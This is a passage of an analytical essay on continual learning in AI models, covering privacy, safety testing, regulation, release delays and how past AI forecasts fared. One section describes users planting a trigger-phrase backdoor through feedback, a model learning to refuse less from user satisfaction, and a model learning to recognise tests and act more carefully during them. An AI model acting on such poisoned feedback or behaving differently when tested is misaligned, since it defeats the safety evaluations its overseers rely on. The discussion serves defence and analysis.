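In a shared model, a rival channel would be using those same weights. A separate adapter keeps the information away from other customers, but the provider still has it. The survey of adapter methods notes that attackers can reconstruct a user's data from the intermediate results of a computation in several ways, and suggests developing encryption to protect personal data during training and use.

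Removing the name later is also difficult. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) notes that a developer can delete a stored document, but nobody knows how to reliably remove something from a model's weights. People in the EU have a legal right to have their personal data erased in many circumstances. If the provider trained an adapter on the recording, it can discard the adapter and train another without the recording. But if the recording went into a shared model that has been updated every five hours for 14 weeks, the provider might have to go back to an old version and redo about 470 updates.

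Privacy is therefore a bigger obstacle to frequent shared updating than to per-customer updating. It also affects periodic retraining, but a developer with months between releases has more time to filter the data and get permission. Cursor's live training shows that the obstacle can be overcome, at least for programmers' work. A hospital or law firm may be much less willing to share its data.

### Users who teach the model the wrong thing

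Patel asks how a lab would stop users from planting a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger. For example, an attacker could repeatedly accept insecure code whenever a file contained an odd phrase. We might expect data from millions of honest users in the same batch to outweigh the attacker's.

The overlap rule for forgetting suggests that honest users' examples may do little to undo what the attacker taught the model. Honest users never type the attacker's phrase, so their examples may have little in common with the attacker's. Ordinary tests won't contain the phrase either. Patel doesn't give an example of this happening to a commercial model. A lab could limit how much any account contributes to an update, but it would want to be fairly sure that the limit worked before letting the public train its best model.

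A model can learn something dangerous even when nobody is attacking it. In one of the Oxford initiative's scenarios, a programming assistant refuses a request, and the user replies that they are a security professional who needs the code for a legitimate test. Most users who say this are telling the truth. If the model learns from user satisfaction, it will gradually refuse less often.

Satisfaction is a particularly bad signal here. Suppose 95 of every 100 people who object to a refusal are honest and five are criminals. If the model gives in each time, all 100 are satisfied, so it can't learn from their satisfaction that helping the five criminals was a serious mistake.

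These problems mainly delay frequent shared updating, because what the model learns from one user can reach everybody. A corrupted adapter affects only the customer who has it, but a criminal customer might deliberately spend months teaching a private version to stop refusing harmful requests. A provider of per-customer updates would have to prevent this while still letting honest customers change the model's habits.

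### Testing a model that keeps changing

Today, safety testers can assume that the model they test is the one people will use. Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview relied heavily on this assumption. According to its 2026 report on the model's safety and abilities, Anthropic ran most of its tests on the final version and also gave the model to government organisations and other outside testers. Before allowing widespread use of an early version inside the company, it spent 24 hours checking whether that version might damage internal systems. A model that changed every five hours would go through four or five versions in that time.

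The Oxford initiative gives reasons why the old results might no longer apply. The programming assistant could pick up hacking techniques from security researchers who discuss them for good reasons. It could learn to recognise tests and behave more carefully during them. It could also forget some of its safety training, just as it can forget other skills.

As with forgetting, each change could be too small for a test to detect. If a model wrongly answers 1% of dangerous requests and each daily update adds 0.02 percentage points, the failure rate after 130 updates is 3.6%. A developer could catch this much sooner by comparing every version with the one that passed the full set of tests. The Oxford initiative similarly proposes limiting how far the model may change before it needs testing again.

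Testing more often could create another problem, because the model might learn from the tests. A lab can keep its own test conversations out of the training data, but it may not recognise those of an outside evaluator posing as an ordinary user.

The initiative also suggests monitoring the internal features that produce a model's refusals. Researchers who had identified 50 of these features could check them after every update instead of trying thousands of requests. This would take less work and might give an earlier warning, but the methods for tracking these features as a model learns don't exist yet.

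Safety testing is most likely to delay frequent shared updates to the strongest models. Dhe next most likely to be delayed is per-customer updating, which multiplies the number of versions to monitor. Periodic retraining fits the current testing system well because each release is a fixed model. A lab could achieve human-level learning privately before solving these testing problems, but it would have trouble releasing the result.

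### Rules written for finished models

The Oxford initiative says that the EU's AI Act, the UK's approach and US executive orders all assume that developing a model and deploying it are separate stages. This is slightly unfair to the AI Act, which allows for high-risk systems that keep learning after they go on sale. Changes that the provider planned and documented in the original assessment don't count as a substantial modification. But a provider can't list in advance everything that a model will learn from thousands of workplaces.

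Some proposals from 2026 would work better. The Decoder reports that a framework Anthropic proposed in June would require a risk report at least every six months, even without a new release. Anthropic's existing voluntary commitments also include evaluations at set intervals. Patel would prefer monthly or quarterly inspections and thinks it is too early to set detailed rules for a technology that may be quite different in a year.

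Anthropic's policy on risk reports requires the company to publish a new discussion when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those in the last report. Because the comparison is with the models in that report and not the most recent version, a long series of small gains should eventually trigger one, though someone still has to notice when the gains have become significant.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed a law requiring a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using one internally. For models with significantly greater capabilities, he also suggested making companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using them to improve later models.

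Either rule could restrict a continuously learning model slightly or severely, depending on what counts as a new model. A lab that updated its model every five hours would produce between 288 and 432 versions during the waiting period. Frequent updating would be impossible if each version needed a separate wait. If updates counted as a new model only once their total improvement was large, the lab could continue almost as before.

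Amodei also wants independent evaluators to have roughly the same access as employees, and Anthropic has begun working with some. Such access suits a changing model better than a single inspection, since the evaluators could examine the training data and follow updates as they happen. Amodei notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated similar steps across the industry.

### How long labs already wait

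Even with fixed models, months can pass between a lab's first use of a model and its public release.

| Anthropic model | Delay | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| First version of Claude | Release about six months late | Uncertainty about its safety |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Six weeks from internal use to the April announcement for selected partners | Hacking ability |
| The same model, by Patel's account | About four months from internal use to public release | Hacking ability |
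| Next model, still untrained in November 2026 | Pretraining at least six weeks late | Securing the weights and improving alignment |

Amodei described the first of these at the Council on Foreign Relations. Internal use of Mythos began on 24 February 2026, according to Anthropic's report, and The Next Web dates the announcement to 7 April. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports the latest delay, which Amodei said no security incident had prompted.

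Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that OpenAI, like Anthropic, releases some models to selected partners first. Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, writes that the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June. During that time, a customer with a notes file could have used it with another company's model, but an adapter for one of the withdrawn models would have been useless.

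None of these delays involved continual learning, so they are only a rough guide. A lab might release a learning feature quickly on a weaker model, or take more than four months to release a strong model whose abilities could grow afterwards. One answer in the safety survey implied a gap of about two years. If a method worked in January 2028, a four-month delay like the one for Mythos would mean a public release in May 2028, and a two-year delay would mean January 2030.

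Waiting periods could also slow discovery. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that Amodei's wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The second milestone is close to human-level learning on the job. Anthropic's own experiment, a 14-day wait, would delay the two milestones by about two and four weeks respectively if it continued throughout. These figures are medians from wide ranges and assume the wait applies to every incremental improvement.

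### Why labs may hurry anyway

Delaying a release out of caution can put a lab behind its competitors. Amodei calls six weeks a very substantial delay when the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The same delay would set a lab back further if models learned mainly from use, since the lab would also lose six weeks of learning. This puts pressure on labs to update a shared model frequently, in particular, because pooled experience improves the model they sell to everybody.

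Per-customer updating offers AI companies a different benefit, because customers would find it much harder to leave a model that had learned their business. Patel compares AI companies with cloud providers, which earn high margins partly because moving a business from one cloud to another is slow and expensive. By contrast, a programmer can currently start a project with OpenAI's Codex and finish it with Claude Code.

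Suppose the editor's learning saves the channel owner no time at first, then steadily more, reaching three hours a week after six months. Switching to an untrained editor and repeating those six months would add about 39 hours of work for the owner. A provider could raise its price quite a lot before switching became worthwhile. Hornstein reports that a new startup, First Person Labs, is also betting that models can become more personalised than they are with today's notes, so the large labs can't assume they will have this market to themselves.

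Patel expects companies to see the danger of lock-in and try to avoid it. Their best protection is to keep a copy of their corrections. A provider can use that archive to retrain an adapter for its next model, but a competitor could also use it to train its own, so a company that has the archive might need only a few days to switch. This gives providers a reason to keep the archive to themselves and large customers a reason to demand a copy before they sign up.

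## How earlier forecasts of AI milestones turned out

Nobody can yet check Patel's forecast of 2032 or Kokotajlo's of 2028, but the dates people predicted for many other AI milestones have now passed. Most forecasters predicted dates that were too late for what AI would be able to do in tests and mathematics, while the heads of AI companies often predicted dates that were too early for what it would do at work.

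### Benchmark scores

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of AI forecasts, including some of his own, with what happened. In August 2025 he joined LEAP, the panel of experts and skilled forecasters, and predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard maths problems with checkable answers. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd hadn't expected a score that high until 2030, and he was more optimistic than most of the panel. By his account, superforecasters (people with the best records of predicting world events) and the general public underestimated AI the most.

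| Test | Forecaster and date | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad | Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.3% chance of AI gold by 2025 | Gold standard in July 2025 |
| FrontierMath | 421 survey respondents, winter 2024–25 | 40% by the end of 2025 | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | The same | 88% by the end of 2025 | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | The same | 62% by the end of 2025 | 82% |
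| FrontierMath | Todd, August 2025 | 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | LEAP experts, late 2025 | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% reliability | Most forecasters | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |

The programming forecast failed fastest. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that LEAP experts answered between 20 November and 20 December 2025, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got 33% on the hard problems soon after the survey closed. Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%. Progress that the experts expected to take five years had arrived in a few weeks. But a reader pointed out that the hard set had only 15 problems, so 33% meant solving five, and the experts'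 forecast for 2026 amounted to solving two.

The 421 people in the winter survey did much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* finds that their median forecast was almost exactly right for FrontierMath, too high for software repairs and too low for security. The respondents were unusually confident that AI would advance quickly, and half of them expected machines to beat people at every task by 2030. Their forecasts for 2025 also looked only a year ahead. Dean and Lifland's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) notes that OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. That raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%, which gave later respondents an advantage.

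Some people were too optimistic even about benchmarks. *2025 in AI predictions* records a forecast that a model would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very difficult academic questions, by the end of 2025. The best model it lists, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 37.2%.

Older forecasts mostly predicted milestones later than they happened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, the source of the 2.3% in the table. Experts gave AI a higher chance of winning gold, but still only 8.6%. Across the 38 questions that had resolved, on climate and other subjects as well as AI, individual participants did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

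Extending a trend is harder than it sounds. Todd says he couldn't tell in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also read benchmark scores as if each percentage point were equally hard to gain, when going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. A fairer measure is the odds of solving a problem,

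o = p / (1 − p)

where p is the score. FrontierMath scores rose from 2% to 40.7% during 2025, so the odds rose from 0.02 to 0.69, or about 34-fold. Nine more months at that pace multiply the odds by 34^0.75 ≈ 14, which gives a score of 91%, close to the 94% that AI got. Adding the same number of percentage points each month would have given only 70%. But a forecaster who started from o3's 24% would have seen the odds roughly double in 2025, and would have predicted about 55%. Both starting points were reasonable.

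The trend itself also changed. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress sped up on three of four measures when reasoning models arrived, and that these models improved two to three times as fast as the others. The three measures mostly cover maths and programming, which developers can easily train models on because a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI found no speed-up on the fourth measure, which gave models five attempts at a task and no outside tools, but it had only about a year of earlier data to compare.

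### Famous mathematics problems

In December 2024 the research group AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences. Todd reports that their median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. The examples they had in mind were the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. In November 2026, about 27 years before that median date, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and the company's AI, Claude, proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes the machine-verified proof as one of several major results from the same ten days.

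Forecasts of when AI would solve a Millennium problem had also been moving in the wrong direction. In Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart's 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, respondents expected this to take 27 years, until 2050, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. That was about four years later than the previous forecast, even though models had improved. But their median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 13 years earlier than it had been a year before.

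LEAP's experts came closer. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. The experts disagreed widely, with a quarter putting the chance at 81% and another quarter at 30%, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Todd put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who predicted it. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

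Todd had expected a bigger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. Others had expected AI to change much more than mathematics before it reached this point. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical computer science colleagues would have agreed that AI solving a Millennium problem was the time to panic. They apparently pictured a machine that could do nearly everything, but the proof came in the same month that Epoch AI found that no model met its standard for an employee. AI can reach a milestone early because the task requires a narrower set of abilities than forecasters imagined.

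Experts' forecasts of AI milestones have sometimes been about right on average. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed a 2016 survey of 352 experts about 32 milestones and judged their answers "just right" overall. Yet Planned Obsolescence found that progress in language models surprised most experts in 2022 and 2023. Both findings can be true, because forecasts that are too early and too late cancel out in an average. For example, by the time of Asterisk's review, AI could write a school essay but not fold laundry.

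### The pace of AI 2027

*AI 2027*, the scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published in April 2025, is unusual because it made dozens of connected predictions with dates. Todd reports that events have moved 70–90% as quickly as the scenario did, and counts it among the most accurate forecasts. If the pace is v, an event that the scenario put m months after publication arrives after

m / v months

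An event predicted to happen after 24 months would take about 27 months at 0.9 times the predicted pace, or 34 months at 0.7 times, a delay of three to ten months. Many readers thought the scenario's timeline was extremely aggressive.

Some delay was to be expected, because the scenario's writers thought a later date more likely than not, even though the scenario followed the path they considered the single most likely. Both can be true because an invention expected soon can arrive many years late but only a little early.

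The pace also varied a lot between predictions. In the scenario, the largest AI company was earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion. Politics moved more slowly. In the scenario, China's government brought the country's AI projects together by mid-2026, but there was no sign of this by August. The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario, and the result depends on which measures it includes. The most dramatic part, in which AI takes over AI research, is set in 2027, so nobody can grade it yet.

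### Predictions that came too early

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks this as missed, because the number of radiologists in the US rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, to 36,024, and there is still a shortage. Given that shortage, his advice about training was bad, and if he meant that hospitals would stop needing radiologists by 2021, he was wrong. But his forecast was about how well AI would perform, which a headcount doesn't measure. A hospital might have software that reads scans better than its staff and still want a person to deal with unusual cases and take responsibility.

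Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025 that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, so by September 2025 at the latest. The Ledger marks this as missed too. AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs, so the forecast was probably months early if Amodei meant companies like his own, though it may still be years early if he meant all the world's software.

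In January 2025 Altman wrote that companies might start using AI agents as workers that year, and that these might "materially change the output of companies". Because he wrote "may", no outcome could strictly have proved him wrong, but the Ledger counts this as a miss as well. Intelligibberish's *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2026) gives it four out of ten, since some companies were using agents but 74% were still struggling to get AI beyond trials, and concludes that Altman was early. Companies arguably did start using agents on time, but the change in output, if it means companies in general, is almost a year late.

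The fourth miss listed in the Ledger is Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Todd is less critical of the company leaders than this list would suggest. He says anyone who assumed their six-month predictions would take six to 18 months to come true would have done pretty well.

### Jobs, output and revenue

In March 2025 Todd wrote that most of the economy would "probably continue pretty much as normal for a while". Most forecasters agreed, and AI has had no large effect on GDP or total employment so far.

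Totals can hide changes for particular groups. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that people with up to a year's experience made up 15% of new hires at the top 15 technology companies in 2023, but only about 7% by late 2025. Some experts on its LEAP panel blamed AI for the fall, and others blamed the wider economy. The median expert expected the share to stay near its late-2025 level until 2040.

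Revenue was the big exception. The winter survey's respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the companies were earning $30.4 billion. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but they passed $100 billion in July. This is consistent with little change in the national statistics, because even if all $100 billion had come from American customers, it would be about a third of one per cent of the US economy.

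People also used AI at work a little more than expected. Most forecasters thought it would assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. Fewer Americans than expected named technology as the country's most important problem. Respondents to the winter survey predicted 2%, and the result was about 0.6%.

The participants in the 2022 tournament who underestimated language models also overestimated green technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, but superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Somebody has to pay for such machines, build them and connect them to a power supply. Software spreads much faster, but a company still has to reorganise its work before an AI that learns on the job is much use.

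### The trouble with keeping score

One of the Ledger's five settled forecasts came true. That is weak evidence about AI forecasts in general, because the site is meant to collect "the loudest public predictions about AI", and loud predictions are often rash. Suppose people make 100 predictions and 60 come true. If a scorekeeper picks up one in 20 of the true ones and one in five of the false ones, the list will have three hits and eight misses, a success rate of 27% instead of 60%. Five forecasts are also so few that, even if the Ledger had chosen them at random, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate would run from under 1% to over 70%.

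Timing also affects which forecasts we can score. We can already score any forecast for 2025, but we can score one for 2054 now only if the event has happened decades early. So the long-range forecasts that we can score today will tend to look too slow. In 2023, for example, researchers predicted that AI would be able to install the electrical wiring in a new house within 17 years. If that is too optimistic, nobody will be able to show it until 2040.

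Loose wording can also make a forecast hard to judge. Ajeya Cotra, who writes the blog Planned Obsolescence, gave a 20% chance that in 2026 AI would write, from scratch, a paper good enough for a top mathematics journal. By August, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions, and she was ready to count the milestone as reached. Then readers objected that the agents couldn't explain the work well enough to write the paper. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she calls the result ambiguous.

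Careful organisations also make mistakes like this. LEAP asked its panellists what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid progress" as the best description of AI in 2030, then reported the average answer, 23%, as the chance of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) points out that these are different questions. A panellist who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects a fifth of the panel to choose "rapid progress", should answer 20% even though they think rapid progress has no chance.

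It is also easy to count one mistake several times. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% to the scores that AI went on to achieve on three language-model benchmarks, as well as 2.3% to the Olympiad gold. If the four results were independent, the chance of all four would be

0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 ≈ 0.00003

or about one in 32,000. But the same improvements in language models lay behind all of them. If one surprise caused everything, the chance could have been as high as 2.3%, or one in 43. The superforecasters were still wrong, but perhaps only about one thing. Todd's misses on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro are related in the same way.

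Finally, half of the events a good forecaster predicts should happen before their median dates, so one early arrival proves very little. The researchers' median of 2054 still looks bad. If the chance of success is the same each year, a median wait of 29 years implies only about a 5% chance of success within two years. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, recommends reporting a range, from the date with a 20% chance to the date with an 80% chance. Under the same assumption, that range would have been 2034 to 2092, and the proof came well before 2034.

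People also tend to give ranges that are too narrow. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, Carlini asked people to answer questions about AI with ranges they were 90% sure would contain the correct answer. On one question, the ranges were so narrow and so far apart that no answer could have fallen within more than half of them.

These records don't help much in deciding between Patel and Kokotajlo. In the winter survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as people who expected them later. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions wasn't clearly related to their views about the long-term risks.

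### Which record fits learning on the job

In each of five fields, Cotra gave AI an 80% chance of doing one task by the end of 2026 and a 20% chance of doing a harder one. Mathematics was well ahead by August, when several systems had already got perfect scores at that year's Olympiad. In logistics, it was unclear whether an AI could organise a child's birthday party for 20 guests, and planning a wedding for 100 was still far off. Cotra thought weak judgement and reliability would be serious problems in a project of that size. Overall, she found that AI was reaching her milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted, but she noted that she had picked tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI.

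The narrower versions of learning on the job look more like the Olympiad. For example, a developer can measure whether a model improves at a board game with practice, and train on the result. On Epoch AI's game, models went from no measurable gain to a clear one within a few months. The five conditions of Knoche's Manifold market are also specific enough for a lab to aim at, although the lab would have to want to release the product.

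Patel's milestone covers all white-collar work, much of which computers can't check. This matters because automatic checking is probably a large part of why benchmark forecasts were so far off.

We can compare the errors by dividing the actual wait by the wait that people forecast.

| Record | Actual wait ÷ forecast wait |
|---|---|
| Researchers on famous maths problems | 0.07 |
| Todd on FrontierMath in the 90s | 0.2 |
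| AI 2027 | 1.1 to 1.4 |
| AI company leaders, by Todd's rule | 1 to 3 |
| Hinton on radiologists, if he meant their jobs | More than 2 |

In June 2025, Patel's median forecast was that AI was seven years from learning on the job as well as people do. If he had overestimated the wait as badly as Todd did for FrontierMath, AI would have reached that level by about November 2026, and it didn't. He could still have overestimated it by less. If the wait is half as long as he expected, AI will reach that level at the end of 2028.

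In the same month, Kokotajlo forecast three and a half years. Stretching that by as much as events have lagged behind *AI 2027* gives a date between May 2029 and June 2030, close to his later guess of "Jan 2029 or 2030". It is reasonable to stretch lab leaders' timelines by a factor of up to three, but doing the same to Patel's would make little sense. He had already adjusted for optimism when he chose 2032, because he thought the people around him expected things too early.

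## Predictions due by early 2027, checked against what has been released

The best-known prediction that continual learning would be solved in 2026 has less than four weeks left to come true. By 5 December, no leading AI lab had announced a general-purpose model that permanently changes its weights as it works for its users. The prediction could still be right, because its author never defined "solved". People often cite two other predictions alongside it, but one has no date and the other has no known author.

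### Amodei's "maybe"

Fortune (2025) dates Amodei's comments on Alex Kantrowitz's Big Technology podcast to 30 July 2025. Kantrowitz read out Patel's complaint that users are stuck with the abilities a model has "out of the box". According to the transcript in The Singju Post (2025), Amodei answered that there was "maybe some evidence" that this problem was "not as difficult as it seems". He expected "scale, plus a slightly different way of thinking about things" to solve it. Transformer quotes him without the "maybe". He gave no date, so events in 2026 can't prove him right or wrong.

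One of his reasons was that reasoning had looked like a fundamental obstacle two years earlier, and it "turned out just to be RL" (reinforcement learning). He also sketched a possible method with an inner loop, where a model learns within one episode, such as editing a single video, and an outer loop, where it learns across episodes. A developer might, for example, give the AI video editor ten videos in a row, with corrections after each, and reward it only for the quality of the tenth. Training would then favour whatever helped the editor use corrections.

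Amodei also thought the problem might not matter much. He argued that ten million copies of a Nobel prizewinner would still make a lot of breakthroughs in biology even if none could read a new textbook. He saw no reason in machine learning why a context window couldn't hold 100 million words, about what a person hears in a lifetime, and said the work needed was in running such a model. That many words is roughly 130 million tokens, or 65 times what Gemini 1.5 Pro could hold.

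Later research supports him on storage, because self-distillation and reinforcement learning both reduced forgetting without a new kind of network. His precedent is less persuasive because he chose an obstacle that had already been overcome. Scaling up also does not get a busy channel owner to comment on more cuts.

### Douglas and 2026

Douglas went further in December 2025, saying that continual learning would "probably" get "solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. gu-log's *Anthropic Researcher's Bold 2026 Prediction*, which gives the source as the No Priors podcast, reports that he also expected AI coding to "go utterly wild" that year and other office workers to start to feel what software engineers had felt in 2025. He was right about coding, by any reasonable reading.

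His prediction about learning is much harder to judge. If a satisfying solution means updating a shared model every few hours, Cursor was already doing that for Tab when he spoke, and extended it to Composer in 2026. If it means a model that learns a job as a new employee would, nobody has released one. Most people who repeated the prediction seem to have meant something closer to the second, and in that sense the prediction is about to fail.

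### A DeepMind prediction with no author

gu-log adds that Google DeepMind researchers at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine learning conference, also expected continual learning to be "fully realized" in 2026. *AI's Leap to Continuous Learning by 2026* has a similar story. Neither names a researcher or a talk. Both mention a "nested" method, which suggests that the story grew out of Nested Learning. But Google Research's *Introducing Nested Learning* presents a research paper, and the paper's lead author doubted that it was enough.

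Sources' *Google’s rise, RL mania, and a party boat* collected comments around the conference, and the people it quoted by name said other things. Paige Bailey, a developer lead at Google DeepMind, expected people to be talking about world models (systems that simulate an environment) and robotics in 2026. Ronak Malde, the one who brought up continual learning, had already left DeepMind to found a startup. Malde thought continual learning would need new architectures, reward functions and data sources. At CoLLAS, a conference on continual learning, the keynote *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) suggested that agents that learn continually might be in wide use "soon", but its abstract gives no year.

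Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, doesn't seem to have shared the supposed forecast either. Toby's Guide's *Demis Hassabis* (2026) summarises an April 2026 interview in which he said continual learning was still unsolved and put AGI at around 2030. The 2026 prediction has no named source or recording, so it shouldn't count as evidence that a second lab agreed with Douglas.

### The market on a breakthrough

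The Manifold market on a "major breakthrough" before 2027 requires a new concept, not just scaling, that makes general language models better at learning from context while in use. The conditions don't require the models' weights to change. People must widely accept the breakthrough as legitimate, and the public must have access to models that use it. The conditions mention the Titans paper as the sort of result that wouldn't be enough.

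A model with frozen weights could therefore meet the market's conditions, while a company that updated every customer's adapter daily might not. The closest candidate is probably that newer models have begun to improve with practice at Earthborne Rangers, which fits the first condition quite well. It is much less clear that a new concept produced the improvement. Outsiders may never find out if companies keep such advances secret, which would make the market hard to resolve. When Kantrowitz asked why Claude was so good at code, Amodei said that Anthropic doesn't talk about that externally.

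In late October 2025, after very little trading, the price on Manifold implied a 40% chance of a breakthrough by the end of 2026. If the daily chance stayed constant over that period and no breakthrough had happened by 5 December 2026, the chance of one in the rest of the year would be about 3%. On the public evidence, NO is more likely, though a generous judge could count something that has already happened as a breakthrough.

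### Daily updates in AI 2027

In the *AI 2027* scenario, the leading model's weights change every day by early 2027, as reinforcement learning continues almost without a break. That date hasn't passed yet. In a comment on Patel's 2025 essay, Kokotajlo explained that the company in the scenario gets there by fine-tuning the model again every week, and later every day, with a growing share of the data coming from real work. He called this a "janky unprincipled solution" that more elegant methods would replace around mid-2027.

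Developers can already update a model more often than the scenario's daily schedule, as Composer's five-hour cycle showed. But Composer wasn't the world's leading model, and a mistake in the leading model would matter more. If "early 2027" means February, the scenario allowed 22 months from its publication. Todd measured progress at 70–90% of the predicted pace, and at that rate daily updates would begin between April and November 2027.

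The scenario's model also stays inside the company that built it. Even if the prediction comes true on time, the public might not know.

### Where each prediction stands

| Prediction | Periodic retraining | Frequent shared updating | Per-customer updating | Human-level learning on the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei: easier than it seems | Already routine | Supported by Cursor's systems | Some support | Unsettled |
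| Douglas: solved in 2026 | True before he spoke | True at Cursor, not announced by a leading lab | Early products only | Not released |
| Manifold: breakthrough before 2027 | Wouldn't count | Not enough by itself | Not enough by itself | Would probably count, but not released |
| *AI 2027*: daily updates by early 2027 | Not enough | Not yet due | Not part of the prediction | Later in the scenario |

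New companies are working on updating models separately for each customer, but they mostly describe what they intend to build. Sequoia Capital says Engram's founders imagine everyone having "their own model that's always training". Another startup, Noeri, quoted in Jack Clark's 2026 newsletter, writes that most AI today is "trained once and then frozen". Noeri has a reason to stress this problem because it is selling a remedy, but its description fits the main models from the large labs.

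### What a lab might have and not release

A lab could have reached one of these milestones privately. Frequent shared updating would be the easiest to keep secret. A company could retrain an internal model every night on its own engineers' work, with their permission, and avoid most privacy problems and all public safety questions.

How much should the labs' silence count against this? Let p be the chance we would have given, before looking for announcements, that some lab has a working method. Let h be the chance that a lab with such a method would have kept it quiet until now. If labs without a method never announce one, then after hearing nothing the chance is

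ph / (ph + 1 − p)

If p is 30% and h is 60%, the silence lowers the chance only to 20%. These numbers are made up, but 60% is plausible for a method that a lab uses only on its own models, given how long labs already wait before releasing ordinary models.

Human-level learning would be harder to hide, because a lab that had it could put the same model into almost any office job and watch it improve, and hundreds of employees would notice. If h were only 10%, silence would reduce a 30% chance that a lab had it to 4%. Hassabis's comments in April also count against an early success at DeepMind. But he can't speak for Anthropic or OpenAI, and he made those comments just over seven months ago.

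We can be fairly confident that no lab has released human-level learning, and probably none has achieved it. The public record contains very little evidence about whether labs use frequent shared updating internally.

### The tax return

Another of Douglas's predictions falls due this month. In June 2025, Patel reported that Douglas and Trenton Bricken, who also worked at Anthropic, expected an AI to be able to do a user's taxes by the end of 2026. The AI would search the user's email, Amazon orders and Slack messages, chase people for invoices, ask the user about doubtful expenses and file the return.

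They were much more cautious on the Dwarkesh Podcast. Douglas didn't think an AI would do taxes "with a high degree of trust" by May 2026, but he said one would "absolutely" be able to fill in receipts for company expense reports by the end of that year. When Patel pressed him on the whole job of doing taxes, Douglas said it would happen "if someone cares about it", meaning if someone trained a model to interpret the tax code. He thought one person-month of effort would be enough. Patel had already objected that a similar answer was "not a real prediction".

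The prediction is hard to judge for the same reason. If no AI can reliably do a whole tax return by 31 December, Douglas can say that nobody cared enough. He agreed more firmly that by the end of 2026 a model would know when to flag doubtful items to the user, though he expected this to be "somewhat tricky".

Patel put even odds on 2028 for a harder version, in which an AI does a small business's taxes as well as a competent general manager could in a week. He thought computer use was roughly where language models had been with GPT-2, four years before GPT-4. Four years from June 2025 is mid-2029, so his date assumes somewhat faster progress. He also noted that developers had no large stock of recorded computer use to train on, and that a model might have to work for two hours before anyone could tell whether it had succeeded.

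The exchange also helps clarify what Douglas may have meant by "satisfying". Patel asked whether models at the end of 2026 would still be unable to do things that nobody had explicitly trained them to do. Douglas didn't really answer, but his condition implies that somebody at a lab has to train the model to do taxes. A model that learned on the job as well as a person wouldn't need that, because an accountant could teach it. Douglas may have become much more optimistic between that conversation and December 2025, but it seems more likely that his "satisfying" solution was something less than human-level learning.

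### Stretching Douglas's date

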